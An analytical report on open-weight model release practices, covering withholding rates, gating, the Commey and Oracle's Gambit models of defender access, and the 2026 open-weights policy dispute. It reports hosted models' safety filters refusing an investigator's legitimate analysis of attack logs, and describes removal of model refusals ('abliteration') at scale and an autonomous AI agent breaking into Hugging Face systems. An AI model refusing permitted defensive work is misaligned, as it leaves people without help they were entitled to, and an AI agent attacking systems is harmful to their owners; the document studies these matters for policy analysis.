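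Charging for open models through licences may not work well enough. Lambert notes that nobody has tested Meta's licence in court, and he expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A developer that is owed a share of a hosting company's income also relies on that company to count its customers' use of the model honestly. Developers avoid these difficulties when they host a model themselves, because customers pay them directly. A company with enough computing power therefore still has a strong financial reason to keep its best model closed.

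## How common is restraint across open-source projects?

The press follows the release decisions of Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai closely, but these companies make only a few of the models that people share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) reports that Hugging Face had about 1.88 million models by August 2025. Nobody seems to have measured how often the developers of such models withhold one out of caution.

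### Why the rate is hard to know

The share of models that developers withhold in a year is W ÷ (R + W), where R is the number they publish and W is the number they withhold. Published models are easy to count, but outsiders don't hear about most withheld models because a developer that cancels a release has little reason to tell anyone.

Suppose developers publish 90 capable models in a year and publicly withhold 10. Outsiders would see a withholding rate of 10%, however many other models developers withheld silently and whatever their reasons. If developers silently withheld 20 more, the true rate would be 30 out of 120, or 25%. If they withheld only 4 of those 30 to prevent harm, and the rest because they could earn more by selling access or because the models were disappointing, the rate of cautious withholding would be about 3%.

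Publicly known cases of restraint also get disproportionate attention. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 made news in the United States, Germany and China, but few reporters write about a model released on schedule. Anyone relying on news reports will therefore probably overestimate how common declared restraint is and miss undeclared restraint entirely.

It is also unclear which models to count. Longpre and colleagues excluded more than a million of the 1.88 million models because each had fewer than 200 downloads. Many of the rest are small or specialised. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, not much more than the second-smallest GPT-2. Publishing a model that could hardly hurt anyone is not evidence of carelessness, so a useful rate would cover only models capable enough that a developer might have reason to withhold them, but there is no agreed list of such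 models.

The nearest thing to a count comes from the two reviews of documentation described earlier. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment for sixteen prominent open models, and Kamachee and colleagues found no staged release among ten families of video models. Developers therefore seem to report staged releases rarely. But both groups looked only at models that were already public, so they would have missed any that developers withheld permanently. The samples are also small. Even if the sixteen models had been a random sample, finding no cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence.

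### Days from announcement to weights

Commey compares the time between announcement and weight release for five models. GLM-5.3 can be added as a sixth. Z.ai presented it on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later, on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Model | Days from announcement to weights | Did the developer give a safety reason for waiting? |
|---|---|---|
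| GPT-2, largest version | 264 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | No wait |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | No wait |
| gpt-oss | 0 | Yes, but for a postponement before the announcement |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | Yes |

Commey's five cases have an average delay of 55 days and a median of zero. Without GPT-2, the average falls below three days. Commey chose the cases to illustrate different ways of releasing a model, and notes that they cannot show how common each way is. Five other models could give almost any average. The developers also eventually released the weights of all five models, so the comparison leaves out models such as Behemoth, which Meta never released.

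The figures leave out any delay before a developer presents the finished model, and a larger sample would not fix this. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice and published it 36 days later than it first planned. This is one of the best-documented safety delays, but it counts as zero days because OpenAI presented the finished model and the weights together. Kimi K3 counts as eleven days, although its developer gave no safety reason.

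Even the starting date can be uncertain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a model called Ox Alpha became popular on hosting platforms before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, so hosted access began before the announcement. Z.ai published Flash's weights under the permissive MIT licence, and the article lists the full GLM-5.3 weights as still to come. Z.ai seems to have held back only the larger model, a distinction that a record with one entry per model family would miss.

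### Gates and licences on Hugging Face

Gated access is easier to count than delay because a model's page shows whether users must accept terms or identify themselves. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, using trained annotators to check the details of 2,875 of the most popular models. Gated models, of which Meta's Llama series is the best known, accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions made up 2.4%, and those that also required them to share information made up 1.2%.

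They describe gating as increasing, and it was more common in 2025 than in the earlier years taken together. The increase has not been steady, though. Models that users could access just by accepting conditions made up a larger share in 2024, at 3.3%.

A share of downloads is also a poor measure of the share of developers who use gates, because gating reduces a model's downloads. Some people give up when they reach a gate, and others download a repackaged copy from an account that may not have one. A company may gate a model for reasons other than worry about harm, such as to learn who its users are or to be able to show that they agreed to its licence.

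Restrictions are much more common in medicine. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 medical models and found that 51.1% were ungated and only a third were both ungated and under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. These are shares of models, so they cannot be compared directly with the 3.6% figure, which is a share of downloads, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers restrict access more in a sensitive field. They may do so because wrong medical advice is dangerous, because they trained on patients' data, or because they fear being sued.

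A medical model's licence may not show all the restrictions on its use. Prov-GigaPath has a permissive licence, but people who want the weights must first agree to use them for research. HuatuoGPT-o1 also has a permissive licence, but a separate ethical statement restricts clinical and commercial use. A program that counted licences would record both models as unrestricted.

Across Hugging Face, models whose licences set rules on acceptable use accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. Models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% in 2025, and what their developers meant to allow is unclear. These figures do not show that developers increasingly use licences to prevent misuse.

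Custom licences make such counts harder still. Z.ai used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2, but the newer model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, but organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review to offer the model to others as a service. Z.ai kept this one safety condition after its two-week delay, but it applies only to a few large hosting companies and not to the small, anonymous users who would be hardest to trace.

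Developers hold back training data far more often than they gate weights. Models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. Restraint would therefore be normal if it included withholding data for any reason. Longpre and colleagues connect the trend to the growing commercial value of models, and developers may also keep data private for copyright or privacy reasons, so the decline is very weak evidence that developers fear misuse.

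### Comparing developers' safety practices

Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Meta had a written framework but released Llama 4 without publicly assessing the model against it. Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type into a model, but not one for testing what the model could do. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed gpt-oss to test it further.

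The researchers argue that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one. Their main example is from spring 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek then updated its open model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a collection of general benchmarks. The contrast is real but weaker than it looks, because general benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Anthropic also sells hosted access to its Claude models anyway, so the warning wasn't why it kept Opus 4's weights private.

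*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later opinion article by the same researchers, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, offers a better comparison. It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations. All three companies were deciding whether to publish weights at nearly the same time, but only OpenAI showed its reasoning. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have run tests in private. The article also argues for common standards and uses cases chosen to support them, so it cannot show how many developers behave like OpenAI.

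*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' disclosures more systematically, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Several questions concern restraint: whether a company discloses the stages of a model's release, its risk thresholds, and any special access it gives to selected users. Among developers whose main model was open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

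These scores measure how open companies are about their decisions, whatever they decide. A company can earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing a very lax one, but it earns nothing for quietly cancelling a dangerous release. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore doesn't show that it holds models back. Scores also depend on participation. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, whereas Wan and colleagues had to gather the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves.

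The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which makes restraint harder to measure. Meta lost 29 points, about half its total, and Mistral lost 37. Some of the fall may come from a revised list of questions and the addition of new companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

Evaluations of a single model can show more about a developer's practice for that release. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability.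 Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

The US government's evaluator, CAISI, gave a less one-sided assessment, calling GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". The model would help develop working exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models. The two evaluators used different tasks, so their findings of "refused none" and "blocked fewer" do not contradict each other.

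Refusals are a poor measure of restraint in releasing weights because users can remove them. GLM-5.2's capability matters more here, since CAISI estimated that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Z.ai published it with no public safety warning, but cited safety when it delayed GLM-5.3 two months later. Classifying whole companies as cautious or careless would hide that change, so a count should treat each model separately.

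### Projects outside companies

Most of the evidence on restraint concerns companies, but their models account for a shrinking share of open-model downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that it fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while the share for models from individual users rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. In 2025, models from volunteer communities accounted for 9.6% of downloads, those from universities for 9.2% and those from non-profits for 5.4%.

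Companies still have more influence than this suggests. Many individuals and communities adapt or repackage models that a company trained, which they can do only if someone has released the weights. Three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A large developer's decision about whether to release a model therefore affects many later releases, while a volunteer who doesn't share an adaptation usually withholds very little.

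Some non-company projects that train their own models have shown restraint, as with GROVER's large versions and BLOOM's licence, but such projects have also published material that companies rarely release. EleutherAI released its Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI its OLMo models, with checkpoints saved throughout training so that researchers could study how abilities develop. Developers that publish these checkpoints can't keep the base model private, as OpenAI kept the one for gpt-oss. But the Pythia and OLMo models were far behind the strongest of their time. EleutherAI said in 2021 that it would withhold a model of unprecedented size, and has never had to do so.

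Volunteers who fine-tune other people's models explain their release decisions less often. One exception is *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of models with their refusals removed. Its author kept five of them private and gated five others after finding no public equivalent. Here an individual applied the marginal-risk test, although requests for access to the gated models are approved automatically.

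### Models with refusals removed

Many other people publish such models freely. For 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. They found 12,360 repositories:

- 3,471 original models;
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run on ordinary computers;
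- 547 models made by merging others;
- 178 datasets that they classed as malicious.

People published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that, after a new tool made the work much easier. At least 1,055 accounts produced them, and 61% of these accounts published only one. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.

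This is good evidence that there is no community-wide norm against publishing models without safeguards. Such a norm would require the people who host, convert and build on models to refuse those without safeguards, but many accept them. One of the largest converters takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its page.

The 12,360 repositories are weaker evidence about what most people think, because they are well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face, and a thousand accounts is a small minority of its users. Some of the makers may not regard removing refusals as dangerous, since novelists and security researchers also run into refusals. The search could not find models that people altered but did not publish. Those who remove refusals are mostly not the developers who released the original weights, so their conduct is little evidence of how carefully those developers decided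 to release them.

The counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a single AI model to sort the search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. The search also left out private collections and other hosting sites, including Chinese ones.

The number of deleted models would be a poor measure of restraint. After the search, one account that had posted 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The owner may have had second thoughts, which would be self-censorship, or Hugging Face may have removed the account for breaking the rules. Copies of the models are still available elsewhere.

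### A record that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how common restraint is by keeping a register of releases that follows the same rules for every model. Commey proposes recording the dates when the developer announced the model, offered hosted access, and published the weights, and when particular groups of users could actually run them. The register would also need to include the developer's reasons and any later change of plan, to separate caution from other motives.

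| Entry | What to record | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The date, and any earlier date the developer promised | gpt-oss, postponed twice before it was announced |
| Hosted access | The date, and who could use the model | GLM-5.3 Flash, offered under another name |
| Weights | The date, the licence, and any missing version or ability | Chameleon, published without image generation |
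| Stated reason | The developer's words at the time, or "none given" | Kimi K3, with eleven unexplained days |
| Later reversal | Withdrawal, late release or a changed condition | VibeVoice-TTS, withdrawn after eleven days |

The most important rule is which models to include, and whoever keeps the register would have to set it before looking at what developers did. The register could cover every model that scores above a fixed threshold on a public test and comes from a developer that has published weights before. That would include hosted-only models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Wonder, which a search of Hugging Face would miss. Because models improve quickly, many unremarkable ones would soon pass the threshold, so the register should also record how each model compared with the best open model at the time.

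Models that are closed now may be opened later. xAI published Grok 2's weights about a year after launching the model, so a survey that stopped six months after launch would have recorded it as permanently withheld. A safer measure is the share of models still closed 30, 90 and 365 days after launch, with each share based only on models launched at least that long ago.

The stated reasons would then give a range for the share of models that are late because of safety. Suppose the register listed 100 models and 30 of them were still closed after 30 days. Developers had cited safety for 6 of those 30, another reason for 14 and no reason for 10. If every stated reason were true, between 6% and 16% of the 100 models would be late because of safety. Two people could classify the reasons separately to check that they agreed.

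Such a register is feasible. GovAI has already studied European delays across 375 releases by four companies, though it examined where models were available and included closed ones. Outsiders could never add the models that developers finished and did not mention, because only the developers can count those. DeepSeek now requires a committee's approval before it publishes its more capable models, so it could report each year how many the committee considered and how many it refused, without naming them.

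## Does holding back one model delay anyone?

A register of releases would record what developers did, but not whether withholding a model kept its capabilities from anyone. People who want a withheld model may steal the weights, wait for another developer to publish a similar one, or build one themselves, as a group at Brown University did with GPT-2.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they expect the step to do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors, so some members may be too optimistic. If the step is harmful, whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic member, and a larger group is more likely to include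 someone optimistic enough to take it.

Suppose N developers have similar models that would do net harm if published, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of ten developers has a 10% chance (p) of misjudging, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of a release is about 65%. If one of the ten decides never to release, that chance falls only to 61%. All ten have to become more careful for it to fall much further.

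When a release would be beneficial, one or two overcautious developers do little damage by withholding it, because somebody else will probably publish. Whether a release would be beneficial or harmful, one developer among many has little influence over what the public can eventually download.

The 65% figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently, which they don't. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges, in a note to an earlier version of the argument, that real decision-makers are likely to have overlapping information. Developers of open models use many of the same public tests and compare themselves with the same rivals. If all ten relied on one faulty test, they would be wrong together. The chance of a harmful release would then be 10% rather than 65%, but none of them could warn the others.

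Developers also react to one another, which can make releases more likely. One mistaken release raises the baseline for everyone who compares a new model with the best open one. Developers' release dates may also be linked. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines 30 frontier releases, eight of them by Anthropic, the leading developer in the sample. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's. This is weak evidence about open models, because Anthropic doesn't publish weights and because frequent releases will often fall close together by chance. Still, Zhang also thinks that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage any single developer from holding back.

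The formula also leaves out self-interest, which can lead a company to publish or withhold a model whatever it believes about the harm.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They describe three ways to follow it:

- The members share their information and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each member corrects their own estimate. A developer about to be the only one to publish should treat the others' restraint as a sign that it may have missed something.
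- The members defer to a vote, a law or an agreed procedure, even if they privately disagree with the result.

American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines. When Connor Leahy announced in 2019 that he planned to release a replication of GPT-2, he invited people to talk him out of it.

One objection to conformity is that it would also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. The objection applies to open models too. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and several of them sell access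 to closed models, so a norm of deferring to that group could protect its members' income as well as the public.

### Who finds a substitute first?

The unilateralist's curse is about whether someone will publish. Commey models how long that takes and who gets the capability in the meantime. In this analysis, a developer withholds a finished model that is useful for attack and defence, which affects three groups differently. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries, using a foreign release, or training their own model on the outputs of a hosted one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, may have fewer of these options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

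Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline example λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of 1.43 years. The cost of withholding to each group then follows in three steps:

1. A group that finds a substitute after T years has the capability from then on.
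2. Access counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of ρ per year, access from time T onwards is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ.
3. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives the group's expected discounted access under withholding, λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

Commey sets ρ at 0.35. Immediate release would then give each group 1/0.35, or 2.86, discounted years of access. Withholding gives adversaries 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09, and defenders 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90. It therefore reduces access more for defenders (by 0.95 discounted years) than for adversaries (by 0.77).

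Releasing a model helps defenders more than adversaries if adversaries would find substitutes faster, and helps adversaries more if defenders would. In one of Commey's examples, where the rates of finding substitutes are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. The comparison assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides. A model that is much better at attack than defence can help adversaries more even if they would soon have found a substitute.

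At the baseline rates, withholding a model delays opportunistic amateurs the most. After a year, about 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, compared with close to 100% of attackers who never look for one. Whether delaying the amateurs justifies delaying defenders too depends on how much harm the amateurs would do.

Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding a model doesn't delay that state, but it can still deprive defenders of a tool and keep the capability from amateurs. A developer who cites hostile governments as a reason to withhold a model should therefore be able to explain why those governments have no substitute.

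### Do defender-first windows work?

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a model before the public gets it. For the window to provide a real head start, they must finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

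μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success. Defenders need two years on average in this example, while adversaries need three months, so even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. With Commey's baseline rates (2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for adversaries), a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time, but a two-week window, the length of Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, would succeed only about 9% of the time.

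Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of such windows in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which models the work on each software flaw. Defenders must find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or study a published repair to learn what it fixed. Because defenders have more to do, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't give defenders a lead. In their analysis, attacks became about a quarter more frequent as the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while defenders' overall welfare barely changed.

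Defenders did better when they had the new model and attackers still had the old one. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues found that the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which reduced attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Anthropic had given selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

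The exact length of the best window means little, because Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves and took the success rates for each stage of the work from five experts simulated with the language model GPT-5.1. When they modelled one flaw instead of two, the best window was typically about 12 weeks. The result that some window is better than none was more stable. When they varied the estimated success rates at random, a window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of models they compared.

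*The Oracle's Gambit* differs from Commey's model mainly in assuming that attackers cannot get the new capability until the developer releases it. That is a reasonable approximation for a developer with a clear lead and good security, but a poor one if a rival is about to publish a similar model.

Landolt and colleagues cite a measured average of about 63 days for the software sector to repair a flaw. If Z.ai's partners worked at that speed and adversaries found substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a two-week window would succeed about 20% of the time. Partners could do better by repairing the most dangerous flaws first, but two weeks is too short for much of the ordinary repair process.

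### Which release policy comes out best?

Commey compares four policies by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from attackers and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. In the baseline example, a 1.72-year window in which defenders get access first scores slightly better than immediate release with default safeguards. Controlled access comes third, and release with minimal restrictions comes last. The comparison capped the window at two years, so Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

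Commey then ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, drawing each input from a reference range, and repeated it with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of cases in which it is best, reference ranges | Share with wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
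| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrow input ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases. Allowing more extreme inputs can therefore make permanent withholding look four times as attractive. The percentages depend on the inputs Commey chose, so they do not give the probability that a policy is right.

The share of cases in which controlled access came out ahead rose from 2.5% to 38.2% as the assumed harm from opportunistic misuse rose from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest. It fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access rose. The share fell less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, when sophisticated adversaries found substitutes faster, so the common argument that "they will get it anyway" is less decisive than it seems.

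Default safeguards do well in these results, even though Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove them, because they still discourage some casual misuse. This is worthwhile if they don't interfere too much with legitimate work. When Commey added delays between downloading a model and using it effectively, immediate release with safeguards beat a window only if defenders were faster than sophisticated adversaries.

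Nobody has measured the factors that matter most, including how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute for a withheld model, how quickly defenders with access to a model can use it to improve their protection, and how many attackers would act only if a model were freely available.

### How soon does an open model catch up?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

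AISI used two kinds of tests. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months before it. The longer tests required a model to attack a simulated network from start to finish. On one with 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier.

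A cheaper model also lets an attacker try more often. At advertised prices, a long run in one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker but cost $1.19.

AISI regards the result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks, and they lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate covers only hacking and doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large improvements AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

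A later test suggests that open models had not caught up with those improvements by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models with strong hacking skills. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag may have changed.

The lag differs from the delay that withholding causes, because a criminal group might steal a closed model within weeks, while a small hospital might be unable to use an equivalent open model years after its release. AISI's figure is most useful as a rough limit on how long a closed developer's restraint can protect anyone. Four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days, so the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues calculated could end after an open model had already caught up.

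An open developer usually has less time, because its closest competitors publish their weights too. Moonshot published Kimi K3, a stronger model overall, 41 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, it might have delayed well-equipped users by about six weeks. It would have delayed others for longer, since few of them could run K3.

### A defender who needed open weights

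Hugging Face had a use for GLM-5.2 within a month of the model's release. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found in July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models through their commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no attack data or credentials left the company. The AI-assisted analysis reconstructed the attack and identified the stolen credentials in hours instead of days.

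This incident shows how restrictions meant for attackers can delay a defender who needs to act quickly. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for another month, Hugging Face would have had to find a different model. An older one might have been enough, but Commey notes that nobody has compared other models on the same task. The providers that refused have not been named, and one incident cannot show how often such refusals happen.

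The case is better evidence that investigators need a model they can control than that everyone should be able to download one. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance. Commey suggests that a provider could support investigators without publishing weights, either by relaxing its filters for those whose identity it has checked or by giving them a private copy of a model to run themselves. Both options would help organisations that had arranged them beforehand, but many small ones would not have done so.

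### The dispute of July 2026

Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a group of companies made a broader version of the same argument in a letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 had prompted the campaign, Google and OpenAI also signed, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

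The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many teams working with open models will find and fix more flaws. They also think relying on a few closed models is risky, because each is a single point of failure and outsiders cannot see when it goes wrong. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

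Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that harmless open models were a public good. American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

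He disagreed with the signatories about who gains from wide access. He thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to benefit more, and his main example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years, even with an effort like the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

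The two sides are partly talking about different fields. The letter's defensive examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw, then distribute a fix electronically. In biology, a model might speed up vaccine research but would help much less with trials, manufacturing and distribution. Both claims could be true, in which case a developer should be more willing to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws than one that is good at designing pathogens. Even for software, though, Landolt and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether equal access is enough for defenders.

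Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei denied that his goal was to protect Anthropic from competition.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This would be one way to address the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer could no longer decide alone whether to release a model. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws may only move the problem from developers to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for everyone. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because it would be in China's interest too.

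### When does it matter that nobody releases?

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

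Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the larger estimate requires an increase nearer 0.3 points or a deadlier pandemic. The number of people willing and able to attempt such an attack is very uncertain. One commenter thought 0.1 points was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists already have many simpler ways to kill people and rarely use them.

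Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. Open weights allow safety research outside the large companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI systems eventually taking control from humans at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. Still, Greenblatt does not endorse release, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. Greenblatt also calls such a release "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless a legitimate and impartial body has made the decision.

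Greenblatt expects open release to do more harm than good once models can greatly accelerate AI research, or copy themselves and operate without human help. The same is probably true of models that speed up the development of new biological weapons. The case for release would also weaken if safety researchers had better access to closed models.

A reader who doesn't share the 30% estimate has little reason to accept the conclusion. Greenblatt acknowledges that release at this level would be harmful if it did not reduce larger risks. One commenter questioned how much research the largest open models support. The commenter had found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest models, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is typical, a developer could publish its small models, keep the largest private, and preserve most of the benefit to research. Another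 participant replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to somewhat larger ones.

Greenblatt's estimate compares a world with such open models to one without any, so no single developer could save 100,000 lives a year by withholding its model. If another developer would publish an equivalent model a month later, withholding would prevent about a month of that risk, or roughly 8,000 expected deaths at Greenblatt's rate. That harm far outweighs what most companies could claim to lose by waiting a month. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile when the possible harm is large enough, even if someone else is certain to publish.

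### Weighing the costs of withholding

The loss to research is partly avoidable. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only by studying open weights. A model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity and on the first few words of its answer. But the company also describes ways to allow such work before the weights are published. A developer can let vetted researchers examine the weights under controlled conditions, or it can host the model and let customers fine-tune it on a service where it can monitor them and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend one.

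These arrangements work less well for small defenders. A developer deciding whom to approve will find it easier to trust a large security company than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Commey accounts for this by assuming that selected defenders have less than half the reach of an open release, reasoning that independent maintainers know different code, languages and local conditions. Nobody has measured the difference, but a head start that excludes these people leaves much of the world's software exposed.

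Because an open release can't be undone, a developer who is unsure has reason to wait, though less so if an equivalent open model already exists. But waiting can also do permanent damage. If a company can't investigate an attack in time because it lacks a suitable model, releasing one a month later won't recover the stolen data.

For hacking skills, giving defenders a short period of early access is easier to justify than withholding a model permanently, at least while open models are only months behind closed ones. Defenders can use the time to fix flaws, and those fixes keep working after the weights are public. They can do less in a few weeks to prepare for biological threats, so a developer whose model is clearly more capable in biology than every open model has more reason to keep the weights private until defences improve, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

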